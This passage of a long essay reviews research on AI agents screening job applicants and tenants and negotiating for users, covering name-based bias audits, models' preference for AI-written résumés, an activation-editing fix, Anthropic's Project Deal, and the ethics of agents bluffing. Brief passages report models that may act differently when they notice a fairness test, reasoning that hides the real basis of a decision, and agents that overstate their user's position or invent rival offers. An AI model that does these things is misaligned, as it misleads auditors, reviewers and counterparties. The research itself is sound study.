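The largest reversals were 3.01 points in favour of Black names, from the small model Llama 3.1 8B, and 5.80 points in favour of women, from Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues don't regard these as an improvement in fairness. That seems right, because a white man whom the model rejects for his name has the same complaint as a Black woman whom it rejects for hers.

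A gap of two or three percentage points is more serious when few applicants get through. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 field experiment, employers called back about 9.7% of applicants with White names and 6.5% of those with Black names. The gap was only about 3.2 points, but White names got about 50% more callbacks, and the ratio of the Black rate to the White rate was about 0.67. If a screen passed 56% of the favoured group, the same gap would give a ratio of about 0.94.

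### Realistic prompts

Most of these tests give the model a short, generic instruction. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested more detailed ones. They started with a simple test that used real IT résumés, changed the names, and added one of four warnings against discrimination. In this setting, the warnings kept the gaps close to zero. They then kept the warnings but added details that a real employer might include: the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

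The gaps returned, reaching 12 percentage points in interview rates, and always favoured Black over white and female over male candidates. Mistral Small 24B's advantage for Black candidates, for example, rose from 2 to 11 points. Adding Meta's company description to the prompt produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking the models to reason before answering removed these gaps, but adding the top-10% instruction restored them.

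Meta's own wording does not seem to explain the gaps. Karvonen and Marks removed every phrase like the one on Meta's careers page about wanting people "from all backgrounds", and the gaps stayed about the same size.

The newest evidence is more reassuring, but it doesn't answer this point. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* tested five 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In hiring, their shortlisting rates for Black and white applicants differed by 0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero. The study also checked whether the models behaved well because they noticed a test. When four identical applications appeared side by side under different names, the models described the exercise as a check for fairness or bias 89% of the time, and always declared a tie. When the applications also differed in quality, the models described it this way unprompted only 2%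 of the time, and their rankings still showed no significant racial gap.

However, the test used minimal prompts with reasoning switched off wherever possible, much like the simple setting in which Karvonen and Marks had found almost no bias. It also used only 12 basic applicant profiles for hiring. Testing the same models with an employer's full instructions, a real job description and a realistic cut-off would give that employer a better guide.

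### Why studies disagree about who benefits

Gao and colleagues' preferred explanation is the further training that developers give a chat model to make it behave well, after it has learned from a vast body of text. This stage may have pushed models from 2024 onwards past neutrality, with later versions settling closer to it. OpenAI's models fit this explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white names, GPT-4o mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4 mini favoured neither. But Gao and colleagues had only one model from 2023, and they did not observe how any model was trained. GPT-4o, which also dates from 2024, still showed the older pattern of favouring white names when Salinas and colleagues asked it what to offer a seller.

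The kind of model may also matter. Embedding models like those in Wilson and Caliskan's study are further trained to match texts rather than to behave well as chatbots, which could be why they kept a preference for white and male names. An employer's system might use an embedding model to find candidates and a chat model to assess them, so the same applicants could face two opposite biases.

Keita and colleagues tested whether models estimate different salaries for equally qualified applicants of different genders and races. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five older models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human resources expert. All ten combinations of model and role gave men higher average salaries than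 women, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. For a woman with an estimate of $50,000, the difference would be about $490 to $1,410.

Part of that gap came from wording. Keita and colleagues wanted to reproduce how people often describe men and women, so the male versions used terms such as "technical lead" and the female versions used terms such as "people manager". When both versions of 300 résumés had the same wording, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Differences between racial groups were less consistent.

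An agent could therefore be slightly more likely to invite a woman to interview and also suggest paying her less. According to *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Nghiem and colleagues found in a single experiment that models favoured some groups when choosing between candidates but gave those same groups lower salaries.

Evidence from real applications is also inconclusive. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used applications for teaching jobs in a large American school district and found moderate race and gender disparities. These were largely the same whichever application documents the model was given and however the researchers framed the task. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* counts this study among those that found favouritism toward women and minorities. The stability of the results contrasts with the sensitivity that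 Karvonen and Marks found, and suggests that some disparities don't depend on a particular choice of words.

### Removing names and editing the model

Besides dialect, a résumé with no name on it can still contain other clues to the applicant's race or gender. Karvonen and Marks replaced names with membership of a college's alumni network. Some résumés mentioned Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others mentioned Georgetown or Emory. Models favoured the applicants from the historically Black colleges. Wilson and Caliskan point to word choice as another clue, citing research in which women's résumés more often used words like "cared" and men's used words like "repaired".

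Removing names from only some applications could make scoring unfair. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared scores for identical résumés with and without names. One Gemini model scored a weak résumé lower when it had a man's or a woman's name, while one Claude model scored a strong résumé higher when it had either. A test that only compared men with women would have missed both effects.

Karvonen and Marks tried a different remedy, which changes how the model processes the file. A model represents each fragment of text as a list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list at each of its many layers. They gave the model texts about people of different races and averaged the activations for each group. They then took the difference between the two averages and adjusted it for how much each number usually varies. The result is a direction along which the model appears to represent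 race.

Let *u* be this direction, scaled to length 1, and let *b* be the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. The edit replaces each activation *v* with

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

where *v*·*u* is the position of *v* along the direction. Suppose the two groups' averages are at 2 and 6, so *b* is 4. An activation at 5.5 moves back by 1.5, and one at 2.5 moves forward by 1.5. Both end up at 4, and nothing else about them changes. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender together, at every layer and for every fragment of text.

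In four open models, the edit reduced gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 points, and usually to below 1. It also worked when an applicant's college hinted at their race, although the directions used in the edit came from separate, artificial examples unrelated to colleges. This is good evidence that the models were reacting to race and not only to the colleges' reputations. General ability, measured by a standard knowledge test, fell by at most half a point for two of the models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma 3 models.

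An employer can only make this edit with access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a commercial model generally lacks. The experiments also covered only two races and two genders, and typically left out detailed job descriptions. Even so, the edit looks more dependable than adding another sentence to the prompt, especially when the prompt changes from one vacancy to the next.

### Applicants who write their own applications

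The largest preference in this research is for text written by AI, rather than for applicants of a particular race or sex. *AI-AI Bias*, the study of product descriptions mentioned earlier, gave models and people the same choices. When GPT-4 had written one of two product descriptions, models picked it 89% of the time and people 36%. The difference was smaller for scientific abstracts (78% against 61%) and film summaries (70% against 58%). Only 13 people took part, so the exact figures for people are uncertain.

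*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether models favor their own writing, using 2,245 résumés that people wrote before AI writing tools were widespread. For each résumé, a model read everything except the opening summary, wrote a new summary, and then chose between its own and the original. After adjusting for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, GPT-4o chose its own summary in about 91 of 100 comparable pairs. That is a bias of 82%, measured as the probability of choosing its own text minus the probability of choosing the human's. The other large models had biases of at least 67%. Models also chose their own summaries in cases where human raters thought the original was better.

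To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists. In each round, ten résumés competed for four interviews, five with human-written summaries and five with the model's versions of the same summaries. Depending on the occupation, the résumés with AI-written summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. Sales and accounting had some of the largest gaps. At 60%, people who wrote their own summaries would be selected at 0.63 times the rate of the others, well below four fifths.

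The effect would probably be smaller in real screening. In the paired tests, the model was given only the two summaries and no job description, so it had little besides style to compare. Qualifications would matter more in a full application. But the preference is so much larger than most of the gaps between names that it could shrink considerably and still cause a real disadvantage.

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they told the model not to consider whether a human or an AI had written the text. In the second, they added two small models with little or no bias of this kind and took a majority vote.

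| Model | Bias at first | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

If the two extra voters chose at random, the vote would still achieve most of its reduction in bias. The bias would fall by exactly half, from 82% to 41% for GPT-4o. Small models may be poor judges of a résumé, so the vote could make the shortlist less biased partly by making it more arbitrary.

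An applicant probably doesn't need to guess which model the employer uses. Xu and colleagues call the effect self-preference, but it was much weaker and less consistent when models compared their own summaries with another model's. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's writing to its own. The simulated shortlists didn't include summaries from other models, so they can't show whether using the employer's model helps an applicant more than using a different one. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reanalyzed the *AI-AI Bias* data and detected no extra preference for a model's own text. The reanalysis would almost certainly have detected a preference of 5 percentage points.

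If so, applicants mainly need access to some good model. *AI-AI Bias* calls the price of that access a "gate tax", which falls both on people who pay to avoid the disadvantage and on those who can't or won't pay.

### Do human reviewers correct the agent?

Employers often respond to concerns about bias by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. A 2024 Resume Builder survey found that only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure and reports an experiment on how much human review helps.

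The researchers had 528 people screen applicants for 16 occupations, ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. The main candidates were equally well qualified, and their names and memberships signalled their race. Participants saw no AI advice, balanced advice, or advice that favoured white or non-white candidates to a moderate or extreme degree. The researchers set the advice themselves, so they knew exactly how biased it was.

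Without advice, or with balanced advice, people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the advice was biased, they chose the group it favoured up to 90% of the time, whichever group that was. In some conditions, the advice could still influence people who thought it was poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status before the task raised the selection of candidates who didn't fit the usual stereotypes by 13%.

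Participants in this experiment had little reason to overrule the AI, because the candidates were about equally good and the imaginary employer lost nothing by following its advice. A recruiter might resist if the agent passed over somebody who was plainly better. But many real shortlisting decisions are between similar candidates, where a bias can affect who is chosen without anyone noticing an obvious mistake.

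An agent's written reasons may not reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. The model's reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases, so a reviewer would have read a plausible account of the applicant's skills and experience.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) presents human judgement more favourably. Using data from a real recruitment platform, it compared recruiters who searched a CV database themselves, an AI system that matched candidates to jobs, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' own lists were fairer in terms of gender than those from the AI alone, and more human deliberation led to fairer results.

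These findings are compatible, because the recruiters who searched on their own had not started from the AI's answer. That suggests asking reviewers to form a view before they see the agent's recommendation. Reviewers also need to see some of the rejected applicants. If the agent forwards 12 of 400 applicants, checking a random sample of the other 388 would at least show whether it is rejecting good people.

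### Tenants

Few audits have examined tenant screening by language models, and the closest work looks at an earlier stage, when people are still searching for a home. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) concerns racial steering, directing people toward different neighbourhoods because of their race. It describes a 2024 audit in which GPT-4 did this, and its recommendations for users who gave no race most resembled those for white users. Steering can affect where someone applies, but evidence of it doesn't show how an agent would choose between applicants for the same flat.

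The hiring results are an unreliable guide to how agents choose tenants. A rental application has less free text than a résumé and more records, such as credit scores, past evictions and criminal charges. If the harm comes from these records, changing the applicant's name will not reveal it. For instance, a test that sent Mary Louis's file to SafeRent twice, once under a Black name and once under a white name, might well have found no difference.

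A useful audit would therefore vary the records as well as the names. Researchers could compare otherwise identical applicants, one with a housing voucher and one with equivalent income, or one with a dismissed charge and one with no charge, to see whether the agent interprets the difference correctly. They could also plant an error in a file and check whether the agent asks about it or rejects the applicant. These tests would be fairly easy to run on a chat model, but the commercial screening products that landlords already use are harder for outsiders to test.

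### When many employers use one screen

A slightly unfair screen can do more damage if everyone uses it. An applicant with a 30% chance of passing each of ten independent screens has about a 3% chance of failing all ten (0.7^10). If all ten screens always produce the same result, that chance rises to 70%, even though the applicant still passes three screens on average.

Most situations fall between these. If four of the ten employers share a screening system and the other six decide independently, an applicant faces seven separate decisions and has about an 8% chance of failing them all.

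Large employers often use the same screening software. Gao and colleagues write that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use software from Workday, the vendor that rejected applicants are suing in *Mobley v. Workday*. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that over 60% of the Fortune 100 use the same résumé-screening service. But employers that share a vendor can still make different decisions. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) notes that outcomes are identical if every company uses the same predictable system and has the same hiring criteria. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, adding a company description was enough to change models' decisions, so two employers using the same chat model with different prompts would probably disagree about some applicants.

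*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) has the best real data, from pymetrics, a vendor of hiring assessments. It found 42 models that each screened applicants for more than one company, so an applicant who failed at one company automatically failed at another that used the same model. It also reanalyzed the 83,000 applications in the large field experiment and found that the share of applicants rejected by every employer was very close to what it would be if employers decided independently.

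That comparison probably makes human employers look slightly better than they would with real applicants. Researchers design fictitious applicants to be broadly similar, but real ones differ, and several recruiters may independently reject the same weak candidate. The pymetrics finding does not depend on this comparison. In a simulation from the same study, each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one pymetrics model, yet many received none for the jobs they had applied to. Some might have done better if they had known to apply elsewhere.

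*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the worry about applicants being shut out of every job is partly mistaken. If ten companies have one job each and 15 people apply, five will end up without a job whether or not the companies share a ranking. Even with a shared ranking, rejection by one company doesn't imply rejection by all of them. In the hiring model in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), companies take turns hiring the best remaining candidate, so the person ranked second loses the first job but gets the next one.

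This is a good reply to the claim that a shared screen must leave more people unemployed. The 70% figure above assumes a fixed pass mark, which a company might lower if it couldn't fill its vacancies. But the reply is weaker on who the five people are. With independent screens, an applicant who is unlucky in one round of hiring has a fresh chance in the next. With a shared ranking, the same people are likely to come last again. *Algorithmic Pluralism* cites Creel and Hellman's argument that exclusion on this scale is unfair to those people even if the system is accurate overall. The critics' paper answers that separate employers can also shut out a group, for instance if they share a prejudice.

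Both sides could accept that mistakes do more harm when many organisations rely on the same screen. If every landlord in a city bought the same report, the dismissed theft charge that counted against Mikhail Arroyo would count against him at every building until someone corrected the mistake at the source. One of the landlords might read the file properly if they each checked records separately.

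## Is it unfair when one side has the stronger agent?

Having the stronger agent isn't unfair in itself, but it can leave the other side worse off. Experiments have often found that a stronger model or better instructions get the user a better price, though neither helps in every case. The case for calling the advantage unfair is strongest when it pushes a price far from what the goods would normally fetch and the losing side had no real chance to notice or go elsewhere.

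### Project Deal

In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a week-long market in which AI agents traded its employees' belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that 69 employees each got $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave, and their answers shaped each agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

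Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know about this difference. They exchanged real goods based on one all-Opus version, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The evidence on unequal agents comes mainly from the two mixed versions.

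In the mixed versions, Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. The 44 items that sold through Opus in one version and Haiku in the other sold for $3.64 more on average through Opus. Anthropic also compared prices for the same item across all 782 deals in the four versions. It estimated that having Opus as the seller's agent raised the price by $2.68, and having it as the buyer's agent lowered the price by $2.45. An item would therefore cost about $5.13 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus, which is roughly a quarter of the average price of $20.05.

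Some of this may not be due to haggling skill. The agents chose whom to deal with, and Anthropic notes that the estimate could be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. The opening price also mattered. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35, so a $20 difference in asking price became a $30 difference in what the owner would have received.

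Participants hardly seemed to notice the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), averaging 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku.

A group of 28 is too small to rule out a moderate preference for Opus. An average near 4 could also hide deals that people thought were unfair in opposite directions. But the participants had seen the results of all four versions, which gave them a better chance of spotting a bad price than a real seller would have. In this experiment, one agent sold a broken bicycle for $38 and another sold it to the same buyer for $65. A real seller who got $38 wouldn't normally learn about the higher price.

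### Do stronger models always win?

An earlier experiment found much larger losses for sellers than for buyers. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real cars, electronics and properties. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also had a budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost.

To measure the disadvantage of having a weaker agent, the researchers compared a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen2.5 models on 39 negotiations that every pairing of these models had completed successfully.

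| Pairing | Buyer's average discount | Change in average price |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buyer, strong seller | 6.1% | (baseline) |
| Weak buyer, strong seller | 3.0% to 5.1% | 1.1% to 2.1% higher |
| Strong buyer, weak seller | 11.3% to 17.4% | 6.9% to 14.1% lower |

Zhu and colleagues describe the losses in the last row as lost profit, but the percentages are falls in the sale price. The fall in profit would be larger. If a dealer buys something for $80 and a weak agent lets the sale price fall by 14%, from $100 to $86, the dealer's profit falls by 70%, from $20 to $6.

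These exact figures are probably out of date, because GPT-3.5 and the small Qwen models were already weak in 2025 and later models make fewer serious mistakes. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports on 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the companies' best models. A user with a mid-range agent therefore has much less reason to fear such a mistake.

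Better models still don't divide the surplus evenly. Ríos and colleagues had six models negotiate with each other, with reservation prices of 60 for the buyer and 40 for the seller. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do better than its opponents in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but a poor buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, even though it scored close to GPT-4.1 on general benchmarks. Someone choosing an agent by its benchmark scores could easily pick a bad negotiator.

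Liang and Xu's results also suggest that the more capable model does not always win. It usually had the advantage when both models came from the same company. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer against a GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share of the surplus fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. The pattern did not hold between companies. Alibaba's best Qwen model was highly capable but kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to other companies' best models, while Google's Gemini kept 48%.

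Project Deal compared two Claude models, so it can't show whether Opus would have had the same advantage over another company's small model. Its dollar figures also depend on the gap in capability between those two models in late 2025, which might be larger or smaller for a newer pair.

### The person who writes the instructions

Two people with the same model can get very different deals. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents negotiating over a 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000, which left $4,000 to divide. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for buying and another for selling. They could test them as often as they liked and earned a bigger bonus if their agents did well. Other participants negotiated over the same car in person.

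The agents' results varied at least as much as the human negotiators' did. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, while the content of the instructions explained 63%. Using a better model made little difference. Liang and Xu also found that instructions had a strong effect. The level of patience they gave each agent accounted for 90% of the differences in shares that their experiment was designed to produce.

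The spread was wider partly because a social norm was lost. In Empiricrafting's podcast interview *Alex Imas*, Imas explains that people often split the difference, whereas agents did so only if instructed to. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by a company that sells simulated buyers, reports that about 35% of deals between people were even splits, compared with 14% of deals between agents. Losing this norm matters most to poor negotiators, because proposing an even split takes little skill.

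eLLMo also reports a reversal between men and women. Women did worse than men when they sold the car in person, but the agents that women instructed did better as sellers than the agents that men instructed. The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* supports this only in part. It confirms that gender helped explain the results even though the agents did not know who had instructed them, and that some effects ran in the opposite direction from those between people. It doesn't specify that women's agents did better at selling, so that detail rests on eLLMo's account.

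Project Deal's results seem to contradict the finding that instructions matter. Employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively didn't pay less for what they bought. As sellers they got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of the increase came from their higher asking prices, and the rest was not statistically significant.

The two experiments tested different things, though. The Anthropic employees answered a short interview, while the participants in the car study wrote a full strategy and could revise it after each test. Aggression may also be a poor measure of skill. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* describes a tournament in which warmer AI negotiators tended to get better outcomes and aggressive ones were more likely to end in an impasse.

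It is unclear how much this will matter outside experiments. Andrey Fradkin, one of the podcast's hosts, expects people to use specialist bargaining agents that depend less on the user's wording. Imas agreed that better design could avoid the problem, and said the study shows that the effect can exist but doesn't predict how large it will be.

### Is a better agent like a better lawyer?

People don't usually call a contract unfair just because one side had a better lawyer. Preparation and skill are normal advantages in a negotiation, and each side can refuse the deal. Even before AI, a shy buyer was at a disadvantage against an experienced salesperson, and an agent could reduce that disadvantage. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) argues that widely available agents could give people help that used to require expensive experts, and suggests that a cheap agent may become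 good enough for most purposes.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether inequality between agents is worse than existing kinds of inequality. It also predicts that agents will weaken online platforms' power over their users. A fair comparison would therefore include the disadvantages people face when they have no agent.

The comparison with lawyers has weaknesses. Someone who gets a lawyer's letter knows the other side has professional help and can look for some too, but the owner of the $38 bicycle gets no such warning. The owner also can't inspect the buyer's agent, and may see the price only after the deal is done.

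Disclosure would help with some of this. Jiaxin Pei, who co-wrote *The Automated but Risky Game*, said in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) that firms should be more open about their use of AI. But a seller who learns that the buyer uses an AI agent still doesn't know how good the agent is. Even knowing the name of the model might not help much, because general ability was a poor predictor of the results between companies. Disclosure is most useful to a seller who can respond by finding another buyer or a better agent.

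The worry that poorer people will lose is plausible, but these experiments do not test it directly. Sharp and colleagues point out that companies can charge more for stronger reasoning and more reliable performance, and that people with fewer alternatives may rely more heavily on their agents. But Project Deal assigned the weaker model at random, and every participant worked for an AI company. Zhu and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence against the worry. Buyers' agents with large budgets settled too readily, and their average discount was up to nine percentage points smaller than that of agents with small budgets.

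Even so, small losses can add up. If someone with a weak agent paid 2% more on $10,000 of negotiated purchases a year, they would lose $200. A wealthy buyer might not care, but a poorer one could miss the money without knowing why they had paid more.

### When both sides gain but the deal is still unfair

The lawyer comparison relies on both sides having agreed to the deal and gained from it. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, in *Exploitation* (1996), defined exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, and argued that this can happen even when both sides accept the deal and are better off than they would be without it.

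Wertheimer proposed judging whether the terms are fair by comparing the price with what informed people under no special pressure would agree to in a competitive market. At that price, neither side profits from the other's poor judgement or desperate situation.

In the earlier example, a seller who needs cash by Friday accepts $45 for a bicycle, $5 more than their minimum. If similar bicycles usually sell for about $80, the seller gets about $35 less than the going rate. The agent has used the seller's deadline to get a price that a seller with more time would refuse, so the deal fails Wertheimer's test. If similar bicycles usually sell for $45, the same deal passes, even though the buyer still gets $55 of the $60 surplus.

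An unequal share of the surplus is therefore weak evidence of exploitation, although many of these experiments measure it. Distance from a normal price is better evidence. A $2.68 difference on a second-hand item may fall within the usual range of prices, which would make it hard to call unfair. The difference between $38 and $65 for the same bicycle is more troubling. If other buyers would have paid close to $65, the owner lost about $27 because of an agent's poor judgement.

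Competition also limits what a stronger agent can take. Haiku might have got more for the ruby if several buyers had bid for it, as they did when Opus was selling. Two-player experiments leave out this protection because neither agent can deal with anyone else. Their setup is closer to that of a small supplier that depends on one large customer. Stanford HAI warns that suppliers with few resources could lose millions as big companies automate their purchasing. These suppliers may find it hard to walk away.

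It seems strange to blame the buyer for a deal that helped the seller, when ignoring the seller would have left them even worse off. Wertheimer called this objection the nonworseness claim. It is a good argument against banning such deals, since a ban could leave the seller with no cash on Friday. It is less convincing as a defence of the price, because the buyer could have paid $70 and still come out well ahead. Wertheimer himself treated whether a deal is exploitative and what anyone should do about it as separate questions.

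What the user knew also matters. A person who buys one bicycle through an agent may not know that the seller's agent is weaker, and it would be harsh to call that person an exploiter. But a company that negotiates with thousands of suppliers can see which ones give way most easily and decide whether to keep pressing them.

Wertheimer's test is harder to apply to the many goods that have no clear market price. A possible substitute is the price that two equally good agents would reach, which is how Zhu and colleagues define a fair negotiation. But that price can depend on which company made the agents' model. In Liang and Xu's experiment, models all played the same game against themselves, and buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. An even split wasn't necessarily the right answer, because the buyer knew more about demand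 than the seller did.

Among other remedies, *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* discusses certifying agents so that they deal only with others of similar ability. Matching could prevent the most one-sided contests, but it would not guarantee fair prices, and it would leave each person with fewer people to trade with.

Another proposal is to give everyone a basic agent. Even a mediocre haggler could do a lot of good, because with a reliable estimate of the bicycle's value it could refuse $38 and wait for another buyer. Liang and Xu similarly recommend that companies with weaker models automatically check that a contract is profitable before the agent accepts it. Neither safeguard would do much for the seller who has to sell by Friday and lacks the time to wait.

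### When unequal agents produce group differences

Unequal skill is different from discrimination. If a buyer's agent bargains the same way with everyone and gets lower prices from sellers with weak agents, it isn't treating anyone worse because of race, sex or age. But one group can still lose more than another if its members are more likely to have weak agents.

The gap between two groups' average losses depends on how much more common weak agents are in one group than in the other. If a weak agent costs a seller *L* per item on average, and the fractions of sellers with weak agents in the two groups are *w*₁ and *w*₂, the gap is (*w*₁ − *w*₂) × *L*. If the loss is $2.68, and 60% of one group and 30% of the other have weak agents, the gap is about 80 cents per item. If 60% of both groups have weak agents, there is no gap, although more people lose money.

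Sharp and colleagues mention cost, language support and digital literacy as reasons why groups might have different agents. Skill at writing instructions could matter too, but it is hard to predict which groups it would favor. If eLLMo's account of the car experiment is correct, delegation turned a disadvantage for women sellers into an advantage.

The agent would be discriminating if it used the group itself as a clue to how good someone's agent is. For example, it might guess from an old-fashioned first name that a seller is elderly and has a free, basic agent, and open with a lower offer. Even if the guess were right on average, an elderly seller with an excellent agent would get the same low offer because of their age. A company could also discriminate before any bargaining starts, by giving weaker agents to customers of a particular race.

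Researchers would need two tests to distinguish these cases. The first would be a paired audit of names in which every seller has the same agent. In the second, sellers would use their own agents and write their own instructions. A gap that appeared only in the second test would come from differences in the sellers' agents and instructions, so removing names from the negotiation would not close it.

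## May an agent bluff, withhold or mislead for its user?

An agent may keep its user's limit secret, but it must not lie about the goods. It is harder to say whether it may lie about the limit or invent a rival offer. American law mostly tolerates lies about a limit, and courts have seldom punished invented offers, but the moral case for either is weak when the other side doesn't know that negotiators bluff this way. In tests, agents often made the user's position sound firmer than it was but rarely invented rival offers. Neither tactic clearly earned the user more money.

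### Four things a seller's agent could say

Suppose a user asks an agent to sell a car and would accept as little as $8,000 for it. A buyer asks for the lowest price. The agent could decline to answer. It could reply that the owner won't go below $9,000. It could say that someone else has offered $8,900, when nobody has. Or it could say that the car has never been in a crash, when it has.

Declining to answer is the easiest tactic to defend. A buyer who knew that the owner would take $8,000 would have little reason to offer more, and the buyer is free to keep a limit secret too. But silence can still mislead, and Sherwood (2021), in *A Lie Is a Lie*, accepts that a misleading omission can do as much damage as a lie. A buyer knows that the owner has a lowest price and isn't revealing it, but may have no idea that there was a crash to ask about. Keeping quiet about the crash is therefore much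 worse than keeping quiet about the price.

### Is a false limit like a bluff in poker?

The best-known defence of bluffing is Albert Carr's 1968 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. He compared business to poker, where nobody thinks worse of a player for bluffing. *Albert Carr on Business Ethics* quotes him as saying that the "ethics of business are game ethics, different from the ethics of religion". He also thought that the law sets the rules of this game, so his defence covers claiming a false limit, and perhaps inventing a rival, but not telling a lie that amounts to fraud.

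A seller might say that $90,000 is the lowest acceptable price for a house when they would take $80,000. *Second Thoughts About Bluffing* (Carson, 1993) argues that such a claim usually isn't a lie, even though it meets standard definitions of one. The reason given is that neither side in a negotiation gives the usual guarantee that what it says about its position is true.

Many people seem to share this attitude. Sherwood cites a small British survey in which respondents judged it less wrong to lie about one's finances while haggling over a new car than to tell a waiter falsely that the soup is cold.

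Sherwood rejects the poker defence. If both sides really had agreed to lie about prices, saying so aloud should make no difference. But then the agent's reply becomes "the owner won't go below $9,000, although this may not be true", and a sensible buyer ignores it, because the bluff only works on someone who at least half believes it. Sherwood also objects that many negotiators have never made such an agreement. A teenager buying a first car may take the seller's word. Even a buyer who expects lies hasn't consented to them, any more than people who have to live in a dangerous neighbourhood consent to being mugged.

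The argument about saying it aloud is the weaker of the two. People can agree to hear some lies without knowing which statements will be false. Players of party games that require lying do this, and they still fool each other. So people can consent to bluffing, but that doesn't show that someone selling a sofa online has consented.

Some philosophers therefore appeal to assumption of risk instead of consent. They argue that someone who knowingly and voluntarily starts haggling has no complaint about being given a false limit, provided it is fair to leave them with that risk. This seems to be the most defensible version, but whether it permits a bluff depends on the counterparty. A car dealer with twenty years' experience assumes the risk, while a first-time seller may not know it exists. An agent that sends both of them the same message often cannot tell them apart.

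Carson later made a further argument, based on self-defence, that people may misstate their position when the other side is clearly doing the same and is likely to harm them by it. Sherwood replies that a lie you have seen through can seldom harm you. Carson conceded that the principle would rarely justify lying, but insisted that even a failed lie can create fears that weaken a person's resolve. It is unclear whether a failed lie could affect software in the same way.

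Dees and Cramton (1991) went further in *Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier*, arguing that the duty to be honest weakens whenever there are no grounds for trust. An agent that buys and sells online deals mostly with strangers, so on this view its duty would nearly always be weaker. That would give it a lot of latitude to mislead, possibly in thousands of negotiations at once.

There is also a practical case against the false limit, which is that the agent doesn't need it. "I'm asking $9,000, and I can't discuss the owner's lowest price" keeps the secret without saying anything untrue, and the agent can still refuse every lower offer. The user loses only the extra pressure that comes from a buyer believing that no lower price exists. (Whether loyalty to the user requires an agent to apply that pressure is a question for the next section.)

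### Invented rivals and lies about the goods

Inventing a rival offer is harder to excuse than lying about the lowest price the seller will accept. Buyers know that sellers exaggerate how firm they are. But a claim that someone else has offered $8,900 is about the market, and the buyer usually can't check it. A buyer who believes it may decide that the car is worth more and that there is no time to look elsewhere.

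Sherwood's main example combines the two. A salesman whose firm has had no enquiries about a new packaging machine tells a customer that others are interested and that his boss forbids discounts. They settle on 20% off, although the boss would have given the machine away to get it tested. Sherwood adds that the people who pay for such a lie may not be part of the negotiation. If the machine packs medicines, patients and health services could end up with higher bills without ever having agreed to a negotiation in which bluffing is allowed.

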